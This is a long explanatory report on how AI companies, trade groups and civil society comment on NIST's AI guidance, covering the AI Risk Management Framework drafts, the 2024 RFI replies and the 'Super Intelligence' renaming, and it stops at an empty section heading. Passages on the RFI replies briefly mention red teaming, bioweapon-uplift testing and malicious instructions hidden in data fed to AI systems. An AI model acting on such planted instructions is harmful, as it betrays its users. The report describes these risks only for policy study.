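# What AI companies ask of US standards bodies: transparency, broad participation and work with government

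## How the US government writes AI standards and how companies comment

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is a US Department of Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards. Its staff keep official US time with atomic clocks. The National credited the agency with setting American standards for data encryption, mobile networks and the internet in *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

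Since 2021 NIST has also had a legal mandate on artificial intelligence. It publishes guidance on how to build, test and manage AI systems, and usually asks for public comments before finishing a text. AI developers, their trade associations, universities, civil society groups and other parts of government reply. Companies' requests are recorded in writing for six pieces of this work, ranging from a general framework on AI risk that NIST began in 2021 to a 2026 inquiry into AI agents. Some requests concern the wording of the guidance, while others concern how much NIST publishes about its methods, whom it consults, and how closely companies and government stay in touch.

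### An agency that advises

In a section of *Title 15*, the part of the U.S. Code that covers commerce, Congress told NIST to advance standards and guidelines for AI and to develop and periodically update a "voluntary risk management framework". The framework may not require anyone to use specific technology products or services. The section contains no power to license a model, inspect a company or impose a fine, so a developer that ignores NIST's AI guidance breaks no law by doing so. In May 2025, in remarks about NIST's AI testing centre, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

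People often call NIST's guidance "standards", though specialists use the word more narrowly. A voluntary consensus standard is a text that the members of a private standards organisation have agreed on. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE both produce them. ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, is the one that American lawmakers cite most often alongside NIST's work. Like NIST guidance, such a standard is voluntary unless a statute or contract requires it. NIST's staff write the agency's guidance and settle its final wording, and outsiders can only advise. In a standards organisation the members settle the wording, so a member company can hold out for a change.

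NIST both writes its own AI guidance and works on private standards. Title 15 requires it to take part in developing AI standards, and Congress intended those standards to come from "transparent and consensus-based processes that are open to all stakeholders". NIST also tries to keep its guidance consistent with private standards by publishing "crosswalks", which match the parts of its risk framework to the corresponding parts of an international standard. One of the first two crosswalks covered ISO's guidance on AI risk management.

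### AISI, CAISI, CAISSI and "super intelligence"

NIST's AI testing centre has had three names, and the comment files use all of them. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page of that name. The centre evaluates AI models under voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and is companies' main federal contact for testing and joint research.

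The newest name reflects a change of vocabulary across the executive branch. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published on its website as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that is not a statute. They don't have to change older documents.

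In the order, "SI" means exactly what federal law already defines as artificial intelligence: machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that humans set. A federal draft about "SI systems" is therefore about AI systems, including a good deal of ordinary software. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean AI that outdoes humans at every cognitive task, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

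The definition could still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), noted that only Congress can enact it and that the order leaves open whether the proposal will become public. The firm also advised companies to think about the language they use in filings and in replies to agency requests, because the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

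NIST quickly posted a notice that it was updating its communications "as directed", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. So far, NIST's list of AI news mixes the old and new terms, with a draft on "SI-Driven Uplift" a few lines away from one on using "Artificial Intelligence" in cybersecurity reporting.

### From first questions to final text

Title 15 calls for NIST to collaborate with outside organisations on its AI risk framework but prescribes no procedure. In practice, NIST tends to follow a familiar sequence of steps, though it sometimes skips one.

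The process often begins with a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which an agency asks questions before it has drafted anything. In January 2026, CAISI published an RFI on the security of AI agents, systems that act towards a goal without constant human direction. According to a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), CAISI asked developers, organisations that deploy agents and security researchers for concrete examples, case studies and recommendations by 9 March. The notice and the replies go into a public file called a docket.

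NIST's staff then write an initial public draft and open a comment period. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, described one such draft, NIST AI 800-2, on how to run automated tests of language models and report the results. NIST released it at the end of January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The latest draft has a longer comment period of 90 days, from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "Uplift" means how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with using other resources.

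After the deadline, NIST can either publish a final text or publish a revised draft and ask for comments again. The AI Safety Institute published a revised draft of its guidelines on the misuse of AI models, which NIST lists as a "second public draft". A second draft helps readers trace the effect of comments, because they can compare the two versions with the comments that arrived in between.

NIST does not have to answer those comments, and it may adopt or drop a suggestion without explaining why. Courts read the Administrative Procedure Act as requiring agencies that write binding regulations to respond to the significant points commenters raise, but that duty does not cover nonbinding guidance such as NIST's.

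The final text remains voluntary. NIST can also offer its work to a private standards organisation as a starting point for a standard. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that one task group in NIST's AI consortium, a body of outside organisations that advises on measurement, is to write "zero drafts" for this purpose. Once such a text leaves NIST, the members of the standards organisation control it. A company that failed to persuade NIST can try again there, where it can help decide the text, not just advise on it.

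### How a voluntary text gains force

Companies would have little reason to argue over single words in NIST's guidance if it stayed purely advisory. It often doesn't.

Procurement is the oldest way for NIST guidance to become mandatory. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. Lawyers writing for Mondaq, a legal news service, point out that federal contractors must implement it under the government's purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. They think a newer draft, SP 800-239 on the security of AI data centres, could become mandatory in the same way once NIST finishes it. Comments on that draft closed on 25 September 2026.

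For AI models, the link to procurement is newer and looser. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, test AI models before agencies use them. FedScoop, in *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, reported that the two also planned guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The General Services Administration was separately circulating a draft contract clause that would let the government run its own evaluations of a vendor's system. Congress has a more direct option in a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2026, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The bill suggests that Lieu sees no such general requirement in existing law.

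State legislatures have gone further. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids, among other things, developing AI systems with the aim of inciting self-harm or crime. National Law Review's *TRAIGA* lists penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The law does not require companies to follow NIST's AI risk framework, but Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that a company can use compliance with that framework, or another recognised one, as a defence.

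California's law on frontier AI, also in force since January 2026, instead requires large developers to disclose whether and how far they build national and international standards into their practice. Colorado shows that a state can soon withdraw the legal force it gives a NIST text. Its 2024 AI Act was the first to require those who deploy AI to align their risk management with NIST's framework or a similar one, but the legislature has since replaced that act with a narrower law on automated decisions, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

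The evidence on litigation is weaker. Fryc writes that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to decide what counts as reasonable care. The general principle is sound, since American courts have long admitted industry standards and advisory guidelines as evidence of how a careful company behaves. But most of the decisions Fryc cites are old and do not involve AI. One from 2000 involved a South Carolina school district, and one from 2012 involved a cruise line. The one AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida ruled in October 2025, shows instead that plaintiffs now sue chatbot companies on the theory that the product is defective. A court could plausibly measure the product against a NIST text in such a suit, but Fryc cites no judgment in which a court has done so. Compliance would not settle every case either, since courts have upheld punitive damages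 against manufacturers that met industry standards while knowing of a danger.

Lawyers writing in Mondaq urged companies to comment on the data-centre draft to make sure it left them "adequate flexibility", and added that NIST is generally receptive to thoughtful contributions. Companies can change a text most easily before it is written into a contract or a statute.

### What a comment looks like

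A reply to an RFI is usually a letter that answers the agency's questions, since there is no draft to correct yet. Once a draft exists, commenters can respond line by line. In 2019, for example, when NIST was preparing a plan for federal work on AI standards, the General Services Administration (GSA) sent in 21 comments on a form with columns for the line number, the reason and the new wording. The form required "specific replacement text" in the last column. Comment 10 reads as follows.

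| Column on the form | What the commenter entered |
|---|---|
| Comment number | 10 |
| Name | Gwynne Kostin |
| Type (editorial, minor or major) | Left blank |
| Line | 273–276 |
| Reason | The passage is "an important caveat", especially in government, where the "safest" approach is to default to the most stringent one |
| Proposed change | "standards and standards related tools SHOULD aim to provide guidance for…" |

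The commenter was a federal employee, but a company's entry on the form would look the same. The request concerns the emphasis of one word, which matters because people who draft standards use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements.

Other entries in the file are less rigorous, and several have an empty last column. One commenter objected that "grow" was ambiguous in a line about growing a cadre of skilled federal staff, and proposed instead that the government invest $100 million in recruiting and retraining.

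### Requests about process and requests about content

The GSA file also contains two kinds of request, one about content and the other about how NIST behaves. Comment 19 is a request for NIST to add an IEEE project on emulated empathy to a list of standards under development. Anyone can check whether NIST has done so by looking at the list in the next version. Comment 9 is a request for a plan to keep up an "ongoing feedback loop" between the public, standards organisations and government. NIST could not meet this request by rewording the list.

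Companies make three main kinds of request about process. Some ask for transparency, meaning that NIST should publish its methods, evidence, meetings and reasons. The AI consortium has lacked this transparency. FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST had shared no public records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments since its launch in 2024. Others are about inclusivity, or who can take part and be heard, such as the request in GSA's comment 18 that NIST track and publish opportunities for participation. Companies also ask for contact with government, such as a single office to deal with, regular meetings or joint testing.

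Commenters use "transparency" to mean both openness in how a standards body works and disclosure about AI systems. GSA's comment 4 uses the second meaning when it calls algorithmic transparency "vital", and whoever builds or runs the systems would have to do the disclosing. A company can sincerely want an open standards body and still resist opening its own models and test data, so a submission that praises transparency may be asking for one kind while arguing against the other.

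Process requests are also harder to check, because NIST may grant one by extending a comment period or holding an extra workshop, and the guidance may never mention the change.

### Telling whether a comment changed anything

When a company asks for a change and the next draft contains it, the company may have caused the change. But NIST's staff may have already planned it, a dozen other commenters may have wanted it too, or the White House may have ordered it. The switch to "super intelligence" is an extreme case of a White House order. That switch alone could make a NIST text from early 2026 and its 2027 successor differ in nearly every paragraph, without any influence from comments.

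A difference between two drafts that fits a request is best described as a matched change, a label that leaves the cause open. Judging how much a match means takes the answers to four questions:

1. What exactly did the submission ask for, and who sent it?
2. Does the next official text contain a change that fits?
3. Did NIST give a reason for the change, and does that reason refer to the comments?
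4. Who else asked for the same thing, and did anyone ask for the opposite?

The fourth answer often matters most. If companies, academics and civil society groups all wanted a clearer definition, its adoption is weak evidence of industry's power. A change that only companies requested, and that others opposed in the same docket, is much better evidence, particularly if NIST's stated reason echoes the companies' argument. Specific requests are also easier to trace, because a distinctive phrase that turns up in the next draft is unlikely to be a coincidence, while "be more flexible" will match almost any revision.

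Comparing the draft with the later version cannot show whether a comment that asked for no change had any effect. GSA's comment 5, for example, only praises the word "trustworthiness" in line 56 of the draft. If NIST had considered cutting the word but kept it because of that praise, the comparison would show no difference.

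## The AI Risk Management Framework and the comments on its drafts

Congress ordered the AI Risk Management Framework in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. NIST spent 18 months on it and published a concept paper and two full drafts before releasing the final version 1.0 in January 2023. The drafts and many of the comments are public, so readers can trace a request from a trade association's letter into the framework, or see that NIST left it out.

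### Eighteen months of drafts

*NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, by the law firm Wiley, lists the early steps. The opening pages of the second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), give the later dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late July 2021 | RFI |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper |
| 17 March 2022 | First draft, with comments due by 29 April |
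| 29–31 March 2022 | Second workshop |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft, with comments due by 29 September |
| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop |
| January 2023 | Version 1.0 |

With the second draft NIST also released part of a Playbook, an online companion that suggests practical steps for putting the framework to use.

NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has 90 entries, and its *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* has 76. The 400 presumably also include replies to the RFI and the concept paper. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Germany's federal office for information security all commented on the first draft. Commenters on the second included Visa, the Recording Industry Association of America, the Innocence Project and the Electronic Frontier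 Foundation.

NIST has described the effect of this input only in general terms. It wrote that the second draft "reflects and incorporates the constructive feedback received". The final text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), says that the comments, the workshops and "many small group meetings" informed NIST's work, but it does not tie any change to a particular commenter. Requests made in small meetings would not appear in the lists of written comments, and those lists may also have gaps. *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft*, from DeepMind, an AI company that is part of Google's parent company, mentions that DeepMind had given feedback on the first draft, but NIST's list for that round does not include the company.

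### The four functions

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

A bank might want an AI system to screen loan applications. Under Govern, the bank decides who is responsible for the system and what rules apply to it. Under Map, it works out what the system is for, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for those problems, such as by checking whether the system rejects applicants from some groups more often than others. Under Manage, it decides which problems to tackle first and what to do when something fails. Govern applies across the whole organisation, while the bank can apply the other three to one system at a time.

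The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. They include being safe, "secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced".

### What ITI asked for in 2021

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association whose members include hardware, software and internet companies. It commented in all four written rounds, starting on 8 September 2021 with a 14-page reply to the RFI.

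ITI (2021) wanted NIST to follow the process it had used to write its earlier Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks, which ITI called "undeniably successful". ITI argued that an open process based on consensus would win support from the people who would have to use the result. It also suggested "policy prototyping", in which companies and others try out draft guidance in practice before its release.

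In much of the letter, ITI argued for flexibility. It pointed out that the same type of neural network can keep a drone from hitting obstacles or help to identify and watch particular groups of people, so the risk depends on the use. ITI wanted criteria to help companies judge how risky a use was, but it did not want NIST to label uses "high-risk". It recommended drawing on the AI standards that a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission was developing. It also asked NIST to recognise that nobody could yet measure some AI risks, and not to let that hold back innovation.

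NIST turned down one of these early requests. It had asked in the RFI whether the framework should cover governance issues, such as the make-up of development teams and ways for people to seek redress. ITI advised NIST to leave governance out of the first version and put it in a roadmap for later, because the document would already be complicated enough. NIST instead made Govern one of the four functions, running through the other three. It also recommends "demographically and disciplinarily diverse teams" in the final text.

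### From ITI's letter to the final text

A year later ITI sent NIST twelve recommendations on the second draft. The fifth returned to risks that nobody can measure. ITI asked for a sentence on the "current lack of industry consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". It cared more about adding that the inability to measure a risk "does not imply that an AI system poses high or infinite risk". Without that statement, a cautious reader could treat an unmeasured risk as a reason to hold a product back.

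The second draft had little on the subject. Its section on measurement opened with one sentence on how hard it is to measure poorly understood risks, then moved on to the complications of using other companies' data and systems.

In the final text, NIST added a sentence after that opening one, saying that being unable to measure a risk properly "does not imply that an AI system necessarily poses" a high or low risk. Further down, it added a paragraph on the "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods", which is ITI's phrase without the word "industry".

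This is a matched change, and the wording is too close to be a coincidence. The phrases very probably came from a comment, but not necessarily from ITI's letter, because trade associations and their members often reuse each other's language.

ITI wanted to prevent the assumption that an unmeasured risk is high, but NIST's wording, "either a high or low risk", also rules out the assumption that it is low. A company therefore cannot cite the sentence as evidence that its untested system is safe. ITI also argued that missing data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology, but NIST did not add that argument to its section on measurement. NIST also kept advice from the second draft that organisations should stop developing and deploying the most dangerous systems until they can manage the risks.

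### Requests that NIST accepted with a qualification

NIST handled several other requests in much the same way. ITI had argued since the concept paper that systems affecting people, such as hiring tools, carry different risks from those that analyse weather data or look for factory defects. NIST added a passage to the final text that allows a lower initial priority for systems that interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data, but warned that such systems can still have "downstream safety or social implications" and need regular assessment.

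ITI also wanted companies to compare AI with the human work it replaces, and described that work as "replete with risk, bias, and other ethical issues". NIST added a paragraph headed "Human baseline", in which it accepted the need for a comparison but described making one as difficult, because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. NIST left out ITI's criticism of human decision-making.

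DeepMind's clearest success was the final framework's description of trustworthiness as a spectrum. DeepMind's reply to the RFI, *Request for Information* (2021), had endorsed wide consultation and asked NIST to encourage risk assessment early in research and thought about longer-term risks from more capable AI. Commenting on the second draft, DeepMind objected that NIST seemed to divide AI systems into trustworthy and untrustworthy ones, and suggested presenting trustworthiness as a spectrum. That draft had described trustworthiness as "greater than the sum of its parts". The final text says it "ranges across a spectrum and is only as strong as its weakest characteristics". The wording about weakest characteristics also makes it harder for a company to excuse a serious weakness by pointing to strengths elsewhere.

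DeepMind also asked for a profile for general-purpose AI (a profile is a version of the framework adapted to a particular use). Version 1.0 did not include one, but NIST published a companion on generative AI in 2024, under an order from President Biden.

Comments also led to small edits. In margin notes on the draft, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade asked NIST to make clear that a passage on "metrics or methodologies" was about risk metrics, and objected that priorities come from measuring risk, not from an organisation's tolerance for it. In the final text, NIST changed the phrase to "risk metrics or methodologies" and moved the paragraph on priorities from the section on risk tolerance to a new section of its own. McClean also complained that "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan, but NIST kept the term.

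### The "Respond" function and other refusals

From the concept paper onwards, ITI asked for a fifth function, "Respond", to cover what an organisation does when an AI system fails, for example after a security breach or when a model's performance declines. NIST had put incident response under Manage. ITI compared this to folding "Recover" into "Respond" in the Cybersecurity Framework, where NIST keeps the two apart. ITI thought a separate function would stop companies from neglecting to plan for incidents, and that the lessons could go into a shared database of good practice.

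NIST kept four functions and did not explain why in the final text. ITI had conceded that its proposal would "significantly alter" the framework, and by then the planned publication date was only a few months away. Adding a sentence about measurement was much easier. The request also shows that industry doesn't only ask for lighter guidance, since a fifth function would probably have given companies more to do.

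ITI also failed to get the criteria it wanted for judging how risky a use of AI is. It had asked for them throughout the process and noted that they were still missing from the second draft. In the final text, NIST told organisations to follow existing rules and guidelines for their sector or, where none exist, to define a reasonable risk tolerance themselves.

ITI wanted NIST to use the terminology of ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management that was due out in the same month as the framework. Failing that, it asked for a mapping between the two texts, and it sketched one that matched Map, Measure and Manage to parts of the standard. NIST kept its own function names but published a separate crosswalk to the ISO guidance. It also published a roadmap for future work, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) noted. ITI had suggested a roadmap in 2021 and again in 2022.

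The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for the second draft to include fuller advice on deciding "whether to build or deploy AI systems at all", and on alternatives that do not use AI. It also asked NIST to address the conflict between organisations that want profits and societies with deep inequality, and warned that the draft might rely too heavily on technological solutions.

The second draft already made everyone involved jointly responsible for deciding whether AI was "an appropriate or necessary tool", and NIST kept that sentence in the final text. Under Manage, the final text also has organisations consider viable non-AI alternatives, which partly meets the ACLU's request. However, the chapter on risk does not discuss the profit motive.

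Industry and its critics sometimes wanted similar things. ITI asked NIST to give more attention in the Map function to foreseeable but unintended uses of a system, and researchers at UC Berkeley asked it to cover misuse more clearly there. A change on that point would therefore be weak evidence of industry's influence in particular. The two differed more on scope. ITI wanted organisations to be free to decide which of their systems the framework covered, while the Berkeley researchers wanted the Measure and Manage functions to address all "identified risks", not only the "most significant" ones.

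### Why companies liked the process

Companies praised the process while it was still under way. DeepMind valued the chance to comment on successive drafts in a "transparent and clearly timed manner", and ITI was happy that the second draft included some of its earlier feedback. The ACLU also applauded NIST for using the comments it had received.

The drafting process appeals to a trade association because NIST announced its deadlines in advance, and each new draft let ITI check which of its requests NIST had adopted and repeat the others. ITI raised the difference between systems that affect people and systems that don't in three rounds of comments before NIST added the passage ITI wanted. Commenting repeatedly takes staff, so a process with many rounds probably favours organisations that employ people to write comments.

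There is less evidence that industry later treated the framework's drafting as a model for other work. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the framework among those that commenters cited when CAISI, NIST's testing centre, asked about AI agents. These citations suggest that the commenters find the framework useful, but not necessarily that they want NIST to draft other documents the same way. ITI did present a NIST process as a model in 2021, but it was the one used for the older Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks.

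### The 2025 order to revise the framework

NIST had planned to review the framework by 2028, with formal input from the AI community. Before that review, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change, according to a notice on NIST's website.

In August 2026, more than a year later, the notice above the extracts from the 2023 text still said that a revised version was "in progress". NIST has meanwhile continued to build on the framework. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which it announced on the framework's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

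The size of the revision will depend on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. The 2023 chapters on risk and on the framework's audience do not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change", though they mention the environmental impact of computing and the value of diverse teams. The DEI instruction applies more clearly to one category under Govern, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility.

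The White House has ordered DEI references removed from the framework, although some of what it wants removed is close to what companies had asked for. In 2021 ITI wanted NIST to make inclusiveness one of the framework's principles, and it called for training data that represent people with a wide variety of attributes. DeepMind wrote that inclusiveness should be "central" to deciding when a system is trustworthy enough to deploy. Representative data and workforce diversity are different matters, and NIST could keep the references to representative data while deleting those to workforce diversity.

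The cause of this revision is also much clearer than that of any change between the 2022 and 2023 texts, because NIST's notice cites the Action Plan. Comments influenced the framework on questions that the government left to NIST, and ITI got two phrases on measurement into it almost intact. But 400 sets of comments did not protect the text on subjects that the White House chose to decide itself. The instruction, as NIST reports it, does not cover the passages on measurement or on systems that do not affect people, so ITI's gains there could survive.

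## The 2024 request for information under President Biden's AI order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write several documents, including one on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images, audio or video. That document was to accompany NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which had taken 18 months, twice as long.

### Six weeks to reply

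NIST published its RFI on 21 December 2023 and set a deadline of 2 February 2024. In the notice, NIST (2023) asked for help with five pieces of work:

- a companion to the risk framework for generative AI
- guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, especially where they could cause harm
- guidelines for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave
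- a report on synthetic content, covering ways to label and detect material that AI has made
- a plan for working with other countries on AI standards

NIST listed dozens of topics under these headings. It asked whether small organisations could afford red teaming, and how to test whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to build. It also asked for ways to improve "the inclusivity of stakeholder representation" in standards work.

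NIST limited replies to 25 pages and was most interested in "specific and actionable" information. It refused confidential material because every reply would go into the public docket. That made the process open, but companies could support their requests only with evidence they were willing to show competitors.

### The 242 entries

NIST lists 242 entries on its website. The table sorts them by the sender's name alone, so the numbers are approximate.

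| Type of sender | Entries |
|---|---|
| Individuals (13 of them anonymous) | 83 |
| Companies | 69 |
| Nonprofits and think tanks | 44 |
| Trade associations and industry consortia | 26 |
| Universities | 12 |
| Professional and standards bodies | 6 |
| Governments | 2 |

A name does not show who employs an individual or funds a think tank, and some senders could fit in two rows. The company Checkfor.ai appears twice, and 20 states share one entry.

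Companies and their associations account for 95 entries, or about two fifths. That probably understates industry's presence, since one association can represent hundreds of firms. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), for example, has nearly 400 members. But "industry" here includes Equifax, GE Aerospace and many small firms, and they did not all want the same things.

About 70% of the entries carry the date of the deadline itself. Another dozen are dated later, and NIST listed them anyway.

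### OpenAI's advice on testing

OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) is mostly about how to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. OpenAI argued that testers should measure how much a system adds to a risk compared with what people could do without it.

OpenAI gave its own study of GPT-4 and biological threats as an example. It randomly assigned half of the participants, who included biology experts and students, to use the internet and other existing sources, and the other half to use the same sources plus GPT-4. It found "at most a mild uplift" from the model, too small to be conclusive. Without the comparison group, a tester who saw GPT-4 produce alarming information could not tell whether a search engine would have been just as useful.

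The method is sound, and it also suits developers because it excludes any danger that existed before their product. It does not show how much extra access to information would be dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged this and asked for more research on interpreting such results.

OpenAI also wanted evaluators to work with outside experts in each subject. No organisation can employ specialists in everything, and outside graders make a study more objective. In the GPT-4 study, biosecurity experts from another organisation helped design the tasks, train the participants in safety and grade the answers.

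Evaluators also need people who know how to draw out a model's full abilities, since a poorly designed test will underestimate what the model can do. OpenAI therefore recommended designing evaluations "in close cooperation with AI experts". Many of those experts work for the developers, so a test that measures a model's full abilities may be less independent of the company that built it. OpenAI did not address that problem in its letter.

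OpenAI cautioned that red teaming can find examples of harmful output but cannot show how likely they are or how severe the harm would be. The findings can also go out of date as the product changes. OpenAI suggested using them as starting points for larger sets of test cases.

### Microsoft's 27 recommendations

Microsoft (2024) used all 25 pages and made 27 numbered recommendations. Much of its submission concerns three gaps in the measurement of AI.

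There is no widely accepted way to prove that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) can give a misleading score if its questions have leaked into the model's training data. Microsoft wrote that it often found the tests it built for a particular product more valid than public ones.

Another gap is that most tests cover models, but people use systems built around models. Microsoft described two such systems, one that summarises sales tables and one that summarises emails. Someone could hide malicious instructions in the data of either, but no single test input would make sense for both, so it is hard to design a standard set of measures for all systems. The remaining gap is in keeping tests up to date, because the technology and the science of measuring it both keep changing.

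Microsoft asked NIST to define the main terms and types of test, set criteria for a good test, and give guidance on building and maintaining tests. It also wanted NIST to keep a catalogue of the risks that matter most to the government and of tests that meet those criteria.

A red-teaming exercise led by outside experts typically cost $25,000 to $75,000 in early 2024, so Microsoft wanted to reserve the method for new or serious risks. It asked NIST for example criteria for deciding when an organisation needs such an exercise.

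Several requests were for closer contact with government. Testing for weapons risks requires security clearances and red-teaming skills, and few people have both. Microsoft wanted lead agencies to coordinate the work so that companies would not have to approach each specialised agency separately. It also wanted NIST to promote "convergence and alignment" on practices among industry, civil society, the US government and international partners.

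Convergence can favour whoever already has a method in use. Microsoft asked the government not to pick "winners and losers" among standards, yet it praised the C2PA specification, a way to attach signed records of origin to images and other media, as a good example of consensus-based work. Microsoft disclosed that it had co-founded the coalition that wrote the specification. It also suggested tracking an MLCommons project in the catalogue, and disclosed in a footnote that it belonged to the group running the project. Neither interest makes the advice wrong, but NIST had reason to check it against other replies.

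### What companies agreed on

Axios summarised several other companies' submissions and found four common themes. Companies wanted guidance that was compatible with other countries' rules and not too prescriptive. They also wanted NIST to work with their experts and use what already existed, and perhaps to give them credit for things they already did, such as watermarking and internal audits. Google asked for a general roadmap compatible with other global standards, and IBM and Salesforce also stressed international alignment. Meta wanted NIST to concentrate on gaps in existing work, while Amazon wanted it to draw on current technical standards.

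Companies have commercial reasons for these requests. A company that sells in 50 countries saves money if one set of documents satisfies all of them, and a company that has already adopted NIST's risk framework does not want to start again. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted any companion to complement the framework and warned against a "one-size-fits-all approach". Commenters have kept asking for continuity. The Technology Policy Institute listed extending existing frameworks first among its takeaways from the replies to the 2026 RFI on AI agents.

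TechNet (2024), a network of technology executives, credited the framework's "transparent development process" with producing a strong document and also recommended a similar process for generative AI. It asked NIST to plan from the outset to turn the resulting document into an international technical standard.

### Where they split

Anthropic and Microsoft gave NIST different advice on benchmarks. According to Axios, Anthropic wanted the agency to put its "limited resources" into building a robust, standardised benchmark for generative AI. Microsoft thought resources should go first into ways to prove that any test is valid. NIST could in principle do both, but it is short of money and has to decide which to fund first. A benchmark built before anyone can check its validity could give false confidence.

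The companies also differed over how to identify AI-generated content. Salesforce did not want NIST's main method to be watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in the content. Microsoft favoured C2PA records, which can show where an image came from if they are valid, and argued that checking one produces no false positives. OpenAI had announced that it would add these records to images from its DALL·E 3 model, but emphasised that anyone can remove them and that social media platforms usually strip them by default. Microsoft also conceded that they can be removed. A missing record therefore reveals almost nothing about an image's origin.

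The sharper disagreement over outside audits was between industry and its critics. TechNet called it "premature" to require independent audits before technical standards for them existed, saying such audits could produce inaccurate reports and expose trade secrets. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside evaluators should have enough access, independence and resources to examine models properly.

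In its letter, TechNet therefore praised transparency in a standards body but resisted some forms of it for companies. Microsoft took a middle course by asking NIST to promote standards that let third parties assess how a company manages AI, which is less intrusive than letting them examine the model.

### Who should form the consensus

Microsoft and Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute, both wanted NIST to build agreement. Microsoft mainly wanted different groups to adopt the same practices. Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) focused more on who would help choose them. The institute wanted civil society and "historically impacted communities" to take part, and cited a letter from the House science committee on the weak science behind AI safety methods.

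Its argument starts from how people use generative AI. The designers of a system that only screens loan applications can list the people it affects and the mistakes it might make, but the designers of a general-purpose chatbot cannot, so they will miss harms that are obvious to a nurse or to someone who speaks a language the model handles badly. Ordinary users can also test a chatbot without technical training, because they only need to write to it.

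Data & Society thought the main obstacles to audits were in the relationships between auditors, developers and customers, more than in the technology. An auditor hired by a customer, for example, still has to persuade the developer to provide access. NIST cannot order a developer to do that, but it could publish sample arrangements that change what all three parties expect. It would probably need people other than engineers to help write them well.

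The institute was also wary of benchmarks, which can rank systems but show little about whether a system suits a particular job. Microsoft had said much the same about specialised systems. NIST has more reason to accept a technical point when a nonprofit critic and a large developer both make it than when only one does.

Business groups supported wide consultation on more practical grounds. On 9 January 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and eleven other associations, including ITI and SIIA, asked NIST for at least 60 more days to respond, saying that the questions were complex and had been published over the holidays. NIST refused. In its response to the request for information, the Chamber complained that haste leads to "sloppy and ill-informed" policy and that businesses could offer only limited feedback.

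Business Roundtable's *Response to Request for Information Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) was milder. The association, which represents more than 200 chief executives, acknowledged the urgency but encouraged NIST to keep taking input and to "take the time that is merited".

### What broad input costs

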